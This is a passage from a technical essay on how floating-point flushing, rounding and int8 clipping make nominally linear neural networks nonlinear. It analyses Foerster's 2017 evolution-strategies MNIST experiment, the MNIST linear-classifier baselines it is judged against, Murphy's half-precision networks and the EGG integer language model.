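ES adds noise to the weights rather than directly to the sums, so a given σ produces different amounts of noise in different units. In a first-layer unit, the noise in z has standard deviation σ × √(sum of squared pixels + 1), which is about 9.4σ for an average image with pixels scaled between 0 and 1. The noise of 0.2 used above corresponds to a σ of about 0.021, roughly two-fifths of the typical first-layer weight at the start of training. OpenAI's post doesn't include a value for σ.

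The averaged slope depends strongly on this choice:

| σ | Noise in z | Slope at z = 0.1 | Slope at z = 0.4 | Slope at z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 0.021 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With very little noise, only units right next to the threshold ever cross it, and the rest have their pointwise slopes. With a lot of noise, the slope is close to 1 everywhere, which is what the formula gives. The perturbations have then blurred the flush away, and ES would be training something close to a linear network. (The calculation is exact only for one unit whose output feeds straight into the score. In the full network, the noise in different layers interacts.)

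In d dimensions the length of v is almost always close to √d, so the perturbed networks lie about σ√d from μ. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, the ES gradient approaches the ordinary gradient of f at μ. The difference between the two gradients shrinks like (σ√d)^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and describes how smoothly the gradient of f changes near μ.

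Cubic functions are a test case for larger σ. The quadratic part drops out by symmetry, but the cubic part can make the ES gradient differ from the true gradient by an amount proportional to σ²d. If σ is proportional to 1/√d, this difference stays roughly constant as d grows, so the ES gradient keeps some information about the curvature. If σ shrinks more slowly, the difference can grow without limit.

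For Foerster's network, 1/√d is about 0.0012. This is only a rough guide to where the local regime ends, because the theorem is about a limit and assumes that the norm of the weight vector does not grow with d. In this network, the initial norm is about 45 and grows with the width of the layers.

The local gradient in the theorem is the gradient of the implemented function, so ES would differ from backpropagation even in this regime. ES would use a slope of 0 for a flushed unit, where backpropagation uses 1. The ES update would no longer reflect the jumps, but it would still depend on which units were flushed, much as backpropagation in a ReLU network depends on which units are inactive.

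The theorem also assumes that f has no jumps within some fixed distance of μ, which is a poor assumption for the flushed network. By the earlier estimate, four or five of the 512 first-layer units cross a threshold on an average image when σ = 0.0012, and about 80 do when σ = 0.021. A batch contains many images, so some units will cross on some of them even if σ is much smaller.

Small perturbations therefore make the jumps harder to use, but do not hide them completely. A crossing changes the score by an amount that does not depend on σ, and ES divides that change by σ. As σ shrinks, crossings become rarer and each one has a larger effect on the estimate. Their average contribution over many images stays about the same but becomes noisier.

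### Substitute derivatives

When the slope that the software supplies for a function is useless, a programmer can keep the function in the forward pass and use the slope of a different function in the backward pass. This is called a straight-through estimator. Bengio and colleagues named it in 2013 and used its simplest form, which treats a hard on/off threshold as the identity in the backward pass, with a slope of 1. Friesen and Domingos wrote in *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem* (2017) that the method was already the most common way to train deep networks with hard thresholds, but that it had no rigorous justification and its errors compound with depth.

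Ordinary backpropagation treats the flush as having a slope of 1, so backpropagation through Foerster's code is already the simplest kind of straight-through estimator. This slope is reasonably close to the true average, which is about 0.77, including the jumps, when first-layer sums are spread out as they are at the start of training. The problem is that backpropagation uses the same slope for every unit and every image.

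How much a network can learn with a slope of 1 depends on the setting. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) considers a network with one layer of on/off units, fixed output weights of equal size, and first-layer weights that all start at zero. Every unit receives the same update, apart from its sign, so the units never come to differ in any useful way. The trained network classifies exactly as a linear one would, even though every unit is nonlinear. Foerster's network starts from random weights and trains all its layers, so this result does not apply to it directly.

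Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, compared three substitutes in networks whose ReLU could output only a few values. They started training from the weights of ordinary trained networks. A clipped ReLU stops rising above a certain value. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, is harder than MNIST.

| Task and network | Bits per activation | Slope of the identity | Slope of ReLU | Slope of clipped ReLU |
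|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2 | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

The identity lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on the small MNIST network, but drastically on the deepest network. Yin and colleagues attribute this to instability. In a simplified two-layer model, they prove that the identity can give a nonzero gradient at a local minimum, so training moves away from the minimum. They saw the same behavior in ResNet-20. When they started from good weights and switched to the identity, the loss rose even with a very small step size.

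*Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) reports a similar gap for units that switch at random. Test accuracy stalled below about 93% when the hidden layer used the identity as its estimator, but rose above 98% with another estimator in that layer.

These results make it plausible that backpropagation with a slope of 1 would do poorly on the flushed network, but they do not prove it. F equals the identity outside the threshold, so a slope of 1 fits it better than it fits an on/off unit. OpenAI's 92% for backpropagation is not conclusive either, because it is unclear from the post whether that run used the tiny scale.

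The averaged slope has an explicit formula, so a programmer could pick a noise level such as 0.2 and use the formula as a better substitute in the backward pass. One backward pass would then give slopes for all 669,706 parameters without the sampling noise of ES. These slopes would still be approximate, because replacing each unit's slope separately is not the same as averaging the whole network's score. OpenAI doesn't report trying this, but the computer scientist Tom Murphy later used a table of derivatives to train networks that rely on half-precision rounding.

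The usual shortcut for supplying such a slope would fail at this scale. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) gives the common one-line pattern, which subtracts a smooth function p from the hard value g, adds p back, and ignores the subtracted copy during differentiation. In exact arithmetic the output is still g. But if g = 0.9 and p = 0.6 in normalised units, the machine flushes the difference of 0.3 to zero, so adding p back gives 0.6 instead of 0.9. The programmer would have to define the derivative separately or apply the pattern to values of ordinary size.

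Whoever writes the substitute must also know that the flush exists, what its threshold is and which operations apply it. If the program later runs on a machine that keeps subnormal numbers, the substitute will describe a function that the new machine doesn't compute. With ES, the programmer doesn't need to know about the flush, and a change of machine changes the scores directly.

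## The 2017 MNIST experiment and what its results establish

Foerster trained the 784-512-512-10 linear network on MNIST with both methods. OpenAI reports these accuracies:

| Training method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| ES, with hidden values near 2^-125 | over 99% | 96.7% |

If the figures cover the full data sets, the network trained with ES misclassified about 330 of the 10,000 test images, while the one trained with backpropagation misclassified about 800. On the 60,000 training images, the ES network made fewer than 600 errors and the backpropagation network made about 3,600.

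Neither result was impressive for MNIST, even in 2017. *The Effects of Hyperparameters on SGD Training of Neural Networks* (2015) found test errors of about 1% for ordinary networks with nonlinear units, and the best published accuracy is 99.91%, according to Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*. The ES figures are interesting only because a linear network should not be able to reach them. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

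1. In exact arithmetic the network is a linear classifier, so it can do no better than the best linear classifier.
2. On MNIST, the best linear classifier does about as well as the network trained with backpropagation.
3. The ES network does much better than that.
4. Therefore its implemented function is not linear.

Step 1 follows from the collapse proof. The comparison is also fair to the three-layer network, because its hidden layers of 512 units are wide enough for it to represent any single layer with ten outputs. A user in the 2017 forum thread *Deep linear networks are okay* trained linear networks of two, four, six and eight layers on MNIST. The networks all levelled off at about the same error, well above that of networks with activation functions.

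Step 2 is the weak one.

### How well a linear classifier can do on MNIST

Published test accuracies for linear classifiers are close to Foerster's 92%. *Learning a Code* (2018) reports 92.83% for multinomial logistic regression, the standard way to train a single linear layer to choose between several classes. *Experimental observation on a low-rank tensor model for eigenvalue problems* (2023) reports about 92% for one linear layer and about 98% for a nonlinear network. *SKYNET* (2013) reports error rates of 8.08% with no hidden layer, 4.15% with 100 nonlinear hidden units and 3.00% with 250. Foerster's 3.3% error rate is therefore what one would expect from a small ordinary network.

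Some linear classifiers do much worse. *Monotone Learning with Rectified Wire Networks* (2018) quotes 88% for a simple one, and the linear network in Murphy's *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023) reached only 81.96%. Murphy left out the usual final step that turns scores into probabilities, and trained on images with random shifts and noise. Foerster's baseline is about as good as the published ones, which matters because a poorly trained linear baseline would make any nonlinear network look good.

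All of these figures show what some linear classifier achieved, so none of them is an upper limit. Hajnal checked every pair of digits and found that a linear function can separate the test images of any two. Seven of the ten digits can each be separated from the other nine combined. A linear classifier fitted directly to the test images would therefore almost certainly score much higher on them than 92%. The usual 92% reflects what linear classifiers learn from the training images, and a strict argument for a ceiling has to use the training accuracy.

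On the training images, Hajnal found seven pairs of digits that no linear function separates: 2 and 3, 2 and 8, 3 and 5, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, 5 and 8, and 7 and 9. This settled a question on which earlier sources conflicted. *Deep Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2019), for example, reports that a linear classifier ran for 16 hours without separating the digits, but a failed search does not prove that no solution exists. Hajnal used a solver that can detect when no solution exists.

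Hajnal's result implies that a linear classifier must misread at least three of the 60,000 images. If a linear classifier with ten scores got every 3 and every 5 right, its score for "3" minus its score for "5" would be a linear function that separates the two digits, which is impossible. The same argument applies to all seven pairs, so the classifier must misread at least one image of one of the two digits in each pair. One misread 3, one misread 8 and one misread 9 would cover all seven pairs, and no two digits would be enough. Three errors in 60,000 is an accuracy of 99.995%, so the result does not rule out a linear classifier with an accuracy of "over 99%".

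The true ceiling lies between 94% and 99.995%. Computing it requires finding the linear rule with the fewest errors, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Programs minimise a smoother loss instead. For a single linear layer with the usual softmax loss, *Newton-MR* (2018) notes that the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. But the classifier with the lowest loss may not have the fewest errors. The loss grows with how wrong an answer is, so training may accept several slight errors to make one very bad error less bad.

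Training a classifier to minimize errors more directly does not always improve accuracy. *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers* (2019) reports 98.19% accuracy with this approach on a two-class version of MNIST, compared with 98.77% for the ordinary logistic loss. This is weak evidence about the ten-digit problem, since the two-class task is easier and the method only approximates the number of errors.

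So 94% is not a proven ceiling, and the best linear classifier probably does somewhat better. But to explain Foerster's result, it would have to avoid more than five in six of the errors that ordinary training leaves. The improvement would also have to carry over to new images, since the ES network's test accuracy is almost four percentage points above the best linear figure quoted here. A linear classifier that gained training accuracy by fitting individual images would be unlikely to manage that. The choice of test images cannot explain the gap between 92% and 96.7% either, because with 10,000 images the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for the lower figure and 0.2 for the higher one.

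Nonlinear features, by contrast, produce this pattern easily. The spiking-network paper used a nonlinear network to convert the same training images into 500 features. With these features, a linear classifier separated all ten digits perfectly on the training images and classified 97.01% of the test images correctly.

This makes step 2 very likely, although nobody has proved it. Step 4 hardly depends on step 2, because the arithmetic already shows that the implemented function is not linear. The accuracies show that the nonlinearity is also useful, because ES found weights with which the network recognises new digits better than linear classifiers normally do.

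### Controls missing from the post

OpenAI does not say which scale the backpropagation run used. The post mentions small activations only in connection with ES, which suggests that the backpropagation run used ordinary ones. If so, Foerster changed the training method and the scale at the same time, and the post gives no result for either change alone. Several other controls are also missing:

| Missing control | Explanation it would test | Does the linear ceiling already exclude it? |
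|---|---|---|
| ES at ordinary scale | ES is simply better at training linear networks | Almost entirely |
| Backpropagation at the small scale | The scale alone is enough, and ES is unnecessary | No |
| The trained weights with subnormals kept | The nonlinearity comes from something other than the flush | No |
| Random hidden layers, training only the output layer | The flush helps even if ES does not adapt the hidden layers to it | No |
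| Repeated runs | The reported run was unusually lucky | Yes for whether it is possible, no for how often it works |

The most obvious omission is a test of ES at ordinary scale, but the ceiling argument addresses it well. ES could have an advantage over backpropagation because it can maximise accuracy directly. At ordinary scale, though, the network would still be a linear classifier for practical purposes, whatever weights ES found. ES could reach 99% there only if a linear classifier that accurate existed, which is unlikely, as discussed above.

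Backpropagation at the small scale might learn something useful even with the wrong slopes for individual units. Without a run that tests this, the experiment shows that ES can train the network but not that ES was needed.

Beating a linear ceiling shows that something in the system is nonlinear, but doesn't identify the source. By the earlier estimate, ordinary float32 rounding is far too small to explain the result. The remaining candidates are flushing subnormals to zero, an experimental mistake, and nonlinear preprocessing of the images, such as straightening slanted digits, although OpenAI mentions no such preprocessing. Running the trained weights with subnormals kept would be the most direct test of whether flushing is the cause.

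In 2017, keeping subnormals would have meant recompiling TensorFlow, but changing the line "scaling = 2**125" in the code would have been an easier way to run nearly the same test. Replacing 2**125 with 1 and keeping the trained weights leaves the nominal function unchanged but moves the hidden values about 37 orders of magnitude away from the threshold. If the accuracy stayed above 99%, the flush could not be the cause of the high accuracy. If it fell to 94% or below, the flush would almost certainly be responsible. The size of the drop would not measure how much the flush contributes to accuracy, because ES chose the weights to work with the flush and the new accuracy could be far below 94%. Flattening the trained network into a single layer, as Murphy later did with other networks, would serve the same purpose.

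Repeated runs matter less here than they usually do in machine learning, because the ceiling applies to every possible set of weights and one network that clearly exceeds it is enough. But a reader cannot tell how many attempts Foerster needed or whether 96.7% is a typical result. If Foerster picked the best moment in training by looking at the test images, the test figure would be slightly too high, though the training figure would not be affected.

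The post also omits most of the details needed to repeat the run: the number of perturbed copies per step, the perturbation size, the step size, the number of steps, the training time and the score that ES maximised. The perturbation size is the most serious omission because it determines how well ES can detect the jumps at the threshold. Without the number of copies and steps, readers also can't work out how much computation the run used. The post gives no ES result for a tanh or ReLU network of the same size, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining 3.3% error comes from the flush being a poor activation function. The training accuracy of over 99% suggests that the error came mainly from imperfect generalisation to new images, not from a failure to fit the training images.

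### What Foerster supplied and what ES found

Foerster chose the scale, 2^125, and ES could not change it because it is a constant in the code, not one of the parameters that ES perturbs. Foerster also chose the task and the network, and placed the divisions so that the first layer's flush would act on finished sums. The mixture of flushing and non-flushing operations already existed in TensorFlow and cuBLAS.

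ES would not have found this regime from an ordinary starting point. At ordinary scale, the perturbations in the earlier example (σ = 0.021) would be more than 10^37 times too large for ES to detect the flush. Shrinking the weights would not help, because even if they all reached zero, the perturbed copies that ES scores would have weights of around 0.02, and nearly all their hidden values would be far above the threshold. Someone therefore had to set up the network so that perturbations of this size could move hidden values across the threshold.

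Within that setting, ES found values for all the weights and biases. According to OpenAI, the nonlinearity lets each layer produce new features that are nonlinear combinations of the features below. This is a reasonable reading of the accuracies, but the post does not analyse the trained weights. For example, it does not give the share of units that the machine flushed to zero before and after training, which would help show whether ES moved the sums towards the threshold, away from it or neither.

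That leaves open how much ES had to discover. The network was probably nonlinear from the start, and even random nonlinear layers can be useful. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) trained linear classifiers on the values inside a convolutional network for MNIST whose weights were still random. The test error fell from about 8% near the input to 2% in later layers. A fully connected network with 512 units per layer would probably gain less from random weights. Still, part of Foerster's improvement may have come from random features that the flush provided without ES. Training only the output layer would show how large that part was.

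### Replications and later discussion

Nobody appears to have published a careful replication. OpenAI's post includes the code that defines the network, but not the training code or the trained weights. The only evidence for the accuracies of over 99% and 96.7% is therefore one report by the group that ran the experiment. The arithmetic behind them is easy to check, and the figures are plausible for a small nonlinear network, but the result deserves less confidence than one that several groups have reproduced.

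Discussion at the time was brief. In the forum thread, one user linked to OpenAI's post and was amazed that such a slight effect could matter. Another asked why one wouldn't just use a nonlinear function from the start. A 2025 blog post, *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic*, lists Foerster's work alongside Murphy's as further reading but does not test it.

Some later research is related to the experiment but does not repeat it. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), published less than three months after Foerster's post, compared ES with gradient training on MNIST but did not examine underflow. Sarkar and colleagues cite the 2017 post in their work on an integer language model, which uses a different number format and network. Murphy's experiments are the most similar and include controls that OpenAI's post lacks, but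 they use 16-bit numbers, a different source of nonlinearity, and backpropagation instead of ES. They can show that rounding can replace an activation function, but they cannot confirm Foerster's figures.

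## Half-precision networks that use ordinary rounding error

Ordinary rounding affects numbers of every size, while flushing affects only extremely small ones, but rounding errors in float32 are far too small to matter to a digit classifier. In *GradIEEEnt half decent*, Tom Murphy made them large enough to matter by using a coarser 16-bit format and, in the most successful networks, rounding hundreds of times in a row. The paper is framed as a student's reply to a professor who teaches that stacked linear layers are equivalent to a single layer. The student objects that the proof rearranges additions and multiplications, which can change the answer on a computer.

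The paper appeared at SIGBOVIK 2023, an evening of tongue-in-cheek research talks at Carnegie Mellon University that welcomes "serious realizations of joke ideas". Much of the text is jokes, but the experiments are real and the source code is public.

Half precision has 1 sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. It rounds by the same rules as float32, but has only 1,024 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, compared with 8.4 million in float32. The spacing is 1/2048 just below 1, 1/16 between 64 and 128, and 1 between 1,024 and 2,048.

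### Two functions built from adding and scaling

Murphy applied a function after each hidden layer, as in an ordinary network, but built it only from adding constants and multiplying by constants. The whole network is therefore linear in exact arithmetic.

The simpler function is plus64(x) = x + 64 − 64. For x = 0.03, the sum is 64.03. The nearest half-precision values are 64 and 64.0625, so the machine stores 64, and subtracting 64 gives 0. For x = 0.06, the machine stores 64.0625 and the output is 0.0625. Doubling the input changes the output from 0 to 0.0625, so the implemented function is not linear.

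The graph of plus64 is a staircase. Its steps are 1/16 apart for positive x and 1/32 apart for negative x, because the sum is then below 64, where half-precision numbers are twice as dense. That makes 49 possible outputs between −1 and 1. (The paper gives 25, which is the correct count for a similar function, x + 128 − 128.)

The second function, grad1, multiplies x by 1 − 1/2048, the largest half-precision number below 1. It does this 500 times, then multiplies the result by 1.3232421875 so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. In exact arithmetic, grad1(x) is 1.036535x.

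All 500 multiplications can be worked out by hand. Half-precision numbers between 1/2 and 1 are spaced 1/2048 apart. For an x in this range, each multiplication would subtract x/2048 in exact arithmetic, which is more than half the spacing but less than all of it, so rounding makes the decrease exactly 1/2048. The same happens at other scales, so each multiplication moves x to the next smaller half-precision number.

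For x = 0.75, or 1536/2048, the calculation is:

1. After 500 steps down, the value is 1036/2048, or about 0.506.
2. Multiplying by 1.3232421875 gives about 0.669.

Exact arithmetic would give 0.777. An input of 1 becomes 1548/2048 before the last multiplication, matching the value in the paper, and the final output is 1. An input of 0.5 gives 0.5. If the outputs lay on a straight line, an input of 0.75 would give 0.75, halfway between these two outputs.

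This also explains the zigzag shape of the graph. Two neighbouring numbers between 1/2 and 1 remain neighbours through all 500 steps. If they end up above 1/2, the gap between them is unchanged, but if they end up below 1/2, the gap has halved. After the final multiplication, the slope is about 0.66 for inputs from 0.5 to 0.744 and 1.32 from there to 1. The pattern repeats between 1/4 and 1/2, between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on, until the numbers approach 2^-14, the smallest normal number in this format. Foerster's flush has a fixed threshold, so it matters only for hidden values near that threshold, whereas grad1's bends affect hidden values of almost any ordinary size.

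By the same reasoning, float32 would need about 4.1 million multiplications for the same shape, and BF16, which has only 7 fraction bits, would need about 62. Murphy leaves open whether such tricks work in BF16, but this calculation suggests that they do. An option such as "-ffast-math" allows the compiler to simplify x + 64 − 64 to x, which removes the staircase.

### Training with a table of slopes

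Murphy trained the networks with backpropagation, which needs a slope for grad1. The formula's slope is 1.036535 everywhere, which misses the zigzag. The slope of the implemented function misses it too, because at the finest scale grad1 is a step function, with a slope of zero almost everywhere.

Murphy's solution was a substitute derivative, as in the straight-through estimators described earlier. A program calculated the derivative of grad1 for the possible half-precision inputs, smoothed out the finest steps and stored the remaining slopes in a table. The slopes alternate between two levels, which matches the calculation above. Because plus64 has so few outputs, Murphy used a slope of 1 for it.

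The forward pass rounded to half precision after every operation, while the backward pass and the weight updates used float32. An earlier version that did everything in half precision trained badly. To save time, the software also looked up grad1 itself in a table of all 65,536 inputs. The table gives the same results as the 501 multiplications, so the trained network can still run using only additions and multiplications.

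### Results on digits, photographs and chess

The tasks were MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and judging chess positions. For chess, accuracy is the share of about 100,000 new positions in which the network agrees with Stockfish, a strong chess program, about which side is winning. Within each task, all the networks had the same layout and starting weights, and only the function after the hidden layers changed:

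| Function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 99.39% | 73.11% | 78.2% |
| tanh | 98.93% | 67.82% | 78.5% |
| Logistic | 98.20% | 56.83% | 72.0% |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 53.56% | 78.9% |
| downshift2 | 94.45% | 46.54% | 68.1% |
| plus64 | 82.66% | 43.60% | 75.4% |
| Identity | 81.96% | 41.07% | 76.0% |

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The logistic function maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Downshift2 shifts the 16 bits of the stored number two places to the right and reads the result as a new number. The identity leaves its input unchanged, so the network in that row is linear.

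On MNIST, grad1 closes 88% of the gap between the identity and leaky ReLU, but only 39% on CIFAR-10. On chess, it has the highest accuracy of the functions tested, but the range is narrow. A linear function can add up values for the pieces and the squares they stand on, which is often enough to tell who is ahead. Grad1's lead of 0.7 percentage points over leaky ReLU is too large to come from the choice of test positions alone, but it could come from random variation in training, since the paper gives only one result per function.

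The comparisons within a column are more informative than the absolute values. Murphy used homemade software and warns that it is much worse than the standard packages. Even the leaky ReLU network did worse on CIFAR-10 than the lowest result on a public leaderboard, which was 75.86%.

The chess networks can also play by choosing the move that leads to the position they score highest. Because of a bug, their training data contained no checkmates or stalemates, so Murphy added rules for these to the playing program. With these rules, the grad1 player did slightly better than a version of Stockfish that makes half of its moves at random.

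### What happens when the networks are flattened

Flattening multiplies out a trained network into a single layer. For grad1, this means replacing each zigzag with 1.036535x. The single layer computes the same function as the network in exact arithmetic, so any large change in accuracy must come from rounding.

| Function | MNIST, as trained | MNIST, flattened | CIFAR-10, as trained | CIFAR-10, flattened | Chess, as trained | Chess, flattened |
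|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grad1 | 97.29% | 39.19% | 53.56% | 30.58% | 78.9% | 58.2% |
| plus64 | 82.66% | 82.01% | 43.60% | 32.76% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Identity | 81.96% | 81.98% | 41.07% | 41.04% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The grad1 networks lose a lot of accuracy on all three tasks. A mistake in the flattening procedure is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the same procedure barely changes the identity networks. Their accuracy shifts by the equivalent of two images on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10.

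Murphy takes these tiny shifts as a hint that ordinary deep networks may also use rounding. The evidence is very weak, since one shift is a gain and the other a loss, and a few images with nearly tied scores would be enough to produce both.

Part of the drop from 97.29% to 39.19% may come from a linear mismatch, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of how much accuracy the nonlinearity adds. Rounding bends grad1 and also makes it less steep overall. The straight line through zero that best fits the implemented function has a slope of about 0.95, so the flattened version is about 9% too steep at each hidden layer, which compounds to more than 40% over the MNIST network's four hidden layers. The excess would not matter if it scaled every score equally, but biases added in later layers pass through fewer of these functions and grow less. Flattening with a slope of 0.95 would be a fairer test,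 but the paper doesn't include it.

Even so, a linear explanation of the MNIST result fails, because the grad1 network's accuracy is five percentage points above the usual 92% for linear classifiers. The flattening test shows that the network depends on rounding, and the comparison with linear classifiers shows that the useful part is nonlinear. Foerster's experiment provides only the comparison with linear classifiers.

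### Why plus64 helps so little

The implemented function of a plus64 network is nonlinear, but it barely beats the identity on MNIST, by 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.5. Plus64 does slightly worse than the identity on chess. The only clear gain is 2.5 points on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 network loses almost 11 points when flattened, so training had made it depend heavily on the steps without gaining much from them. The chess network improves slightly when flattened, although the paper says flattening made plus64 worse in every case.

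The weak results have two likely causes. First, plus64 stays very close to x. It differs from x by at most 1/32 for inputs between −1 and 1, and such errors partly cancel in a sum over many units. By comparison, grad1 is as much as 0.08 below x, and one part of its graph is twice as steep as the other. Second, training uses a slope of 1, which gives backpropagation no information about where the steps are. Murphy blames this slope and the small number of possible outputs. Training plus64 with ES, or with a smoothed slope, would help to separate these explanations.

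A stronger nonlinearity doesn't guarantee success either. On chess, the logistic function and downshift2 both do worse than no activation function. The identity's low score also doesn't prove that its networks can't do better. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) includes the identity among the activation functions that let large enough floating-point networks represent any function over a wide range of inputs.

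### Why the linear baseline is below 92%

The identity network reaches 81.96% on MNIST, ten points below Foerster's linear baseline. Much of the difference probably comes from the lack of a softmax, which converts scores to probabilities. Murphy left softmax out to keep the linear models truly linear, but acknowledges that it suits the task better.

*Least squares data fitting*, a set of UCLA lecture slides, fits a linear function for each digit by minimising squared error, with a target of +1 for images of that digit and −1 for all others. The test accuracy is 86.1%. Squared error can lower accuracy because it also penalises scores that are correct by a wide margin. A score of 3 for the correct digit gets the same penalty as a score of −1. Adding 5,000 random ReLU features and fitting the same way raised accuracy to 97.4%, so this fitting method limits accuracy much less when nonlinear features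 are available.

Randomly shifting the training images by up to two pixels in any direction may account for some of the rest. A linear classifier has one fixed weight per pixel for each digit, so training on shifted images favours weights that work tolerably in every position. The MNIST test images are already centred, so this compromise has little benefit on them. Poor training settings or the sparse connections in two of the layers could also have lowered the score.

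Preparing the images differently can instead raise a linear baseline's accuracy. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists 88.0% for a linear classifier on the original images and 91.6% after straightening slanted digits. The grad1 network beats all these figures, so its result does not depend on a weak baseline. Because plus64 beats only the linear network in the same experiment, its small advantage does depend on one.

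### Exact computation from rounding

The rest of the paper explores what else rounding can do. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant never reverses the order of two numbers, even with rounding, so a chain of these steps can only produce functions that never decrease. Using x more than once removes this limit. For example, x − 4096 − x + 4096 is always 0 in exact arithmetic. In half precision, working from left to right, it produces a series of square pulses, with values of 0 at x = −1, 2 at x = −1.5 and 0 again at x = −3.

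Murphy used a computer search to find combinations that are each nonzero on only one of 256 small intervals. Multiplying each by a chosen number and adding the results can produce any table that maps one byte to another. A random number generator built from such tables passed all 106 tests in Big Crush, a demanding statistical suite. It produces only 25.8 bytes per second, so the tests ran on equivalent integer code.

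A simpler approach stores the whole numbers from 0 to 255 exactly and uses rounding to halve them, dropping any remainder. The program multiplies a number by 0.49853515625, adds 1741 and then subtracts 1741. Between 1024 and 2048, half precision can hold only whole numbers, so the addition removes the fraction. The multiplier has to be slightly below 0.5, because halving 1 exactly and adding 1741 would give 1741.5, a tie that the machine would round up to 1742.

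This operation is enough to compute XOR. If a and b are each 0 or 1, half of a + b with the remainder dropped is 1 only when both are 1. Subtracting twice that value from a + b gives XOR:

| a + b | After multiplying | Stored after adding 1741 | After subtracting 1741 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1741 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4985 | 1741 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9971 | 1742 | 1 | 0 |

This network works at ordinary scale with standard rounding, unlike the earlier XOR network. Its nominal function is about 0.003(a + b), which is close to zero for all four inputs.

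Murphy used these pieces to build addition, comparison and the other operations of an 8-bit processor, and then to emulate the processor in the Nintendo Entertainment System. A fixed sequence of additions and multiplications cannot select which instruction to run. The emulator therefore runs all 256 instructions on separate copies of the processor's registers, sets the results of the 255 unwanted ones to zero and adds all the results together. Ordinary code still handles memory access and decides when to interrupt the processor.

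These constructions came from hand design and computer search, so they show what rounding can compute without showing that training would find it. The emulator completed the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* at 0.1154 frames per second. At that speed, the level's 2,210 frames take a little over five hours. (The paper's figure of 19,143 minutes should be in seconds.)

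## An integer language model with no explicit activation functions

Eight years after the MNIST experiment, Foerster was one of the senior researchers behind EGG, a small language model that computes entirely in whole numbers. Sarkar and colleagues introduced EGG in the November 2025 paper that also describes their low-rank version of ES. They presented a revised version of the paper in 2026 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

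EGG stands for Evolved Generative GRU. A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, reads text one character at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each one. GRUs normally use tanh and the logistic function. EGG uses neither, and it also omits the usual activation function between the two layers of its feed-forward blocks. It relies instead on clipping, which means that when a result is too large for an 8-bit integer, the program stores the largest value allowed. Sarkar and colleagues cite the 2017 result as their inspiration.

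### How clipping changes the answer

Every weight in EGG is an int8 number, a whole number stored in 8 bits. The format runs from −128 to 127, but EGG leaves out −128 to make the range symmetric. To multiply a list u of n activations by a weight matrix M, the program computes

clip(uM / (16√n)).

The GPU adds up the products in 32-bit integers, which have ample room for the sum. The program then divides the sum by 16√n, clips the result to the range −127 to 127, and stores it as int8.

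The division keeps the activations at a steady size. The starting weights are standard normal numbers multiplied by 16 and rounded, so a sum of n products is typically 16√n times as large as a single activation. All the widths are powers of 4, which makes 16√n a power of two. Dividing then only requires a right shift, which drops the lowest 8 bits for 256 inputs and the lowest 9 for 1,024.

Two layers of this kind can compute XOR. Take n = 4 and leave two of the four inputs at zero, so that the divisor is 32. The other two inputs, x and y, are each 0 or 127:

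p = clip((32x + 32y) / 32)

q = clip((16x + 16y) / 32)

output = clip((32p − 32q) / 32)

In exact arithmetic p is x + y, q is half of that, and the output is (x + y)/2.

| x, y | Nominal output | p | q | Output with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 127, 0 | 63.5 | 127 | 63 | 64 |
| 0, 127 | 63.5 | 127 | 63 | 64 |
| 127, 127 | 127 | 127 instead of 254 | 127 | 0 |

The function is XOR because clipping reduces p from 254 to 127 in the last row, and q then cancels it. The right shift also rounds q down by 0.5 in the middle rows. The function would still be XOR without this rounding, with outputs of 63.5 in those rows.

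### Whether clipping differs from an activation function

Clipping to a symmetric range is a standard activation function called hard tanh, and converting to int8 doesn't apply it automatically. An ordinary conversion from 32 to 8 bits usually keeps the lowest 8 bits, which turns 200 into −56. A saturating conversion would stop at 127 but could still produce −128. A program that follows EGG's definition therefore has to clip at ±127 as a separate step, whereas the 2017 code contained no instruction to flush tiny numbers to zero.

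Researchers had already used clipping on purpose in low-precision networks. *PACT* (2018) describes it as a remedy for ReLU's unlimited range, which is hard to represent with a few bits, and uses backpropagation to learn where to clip.

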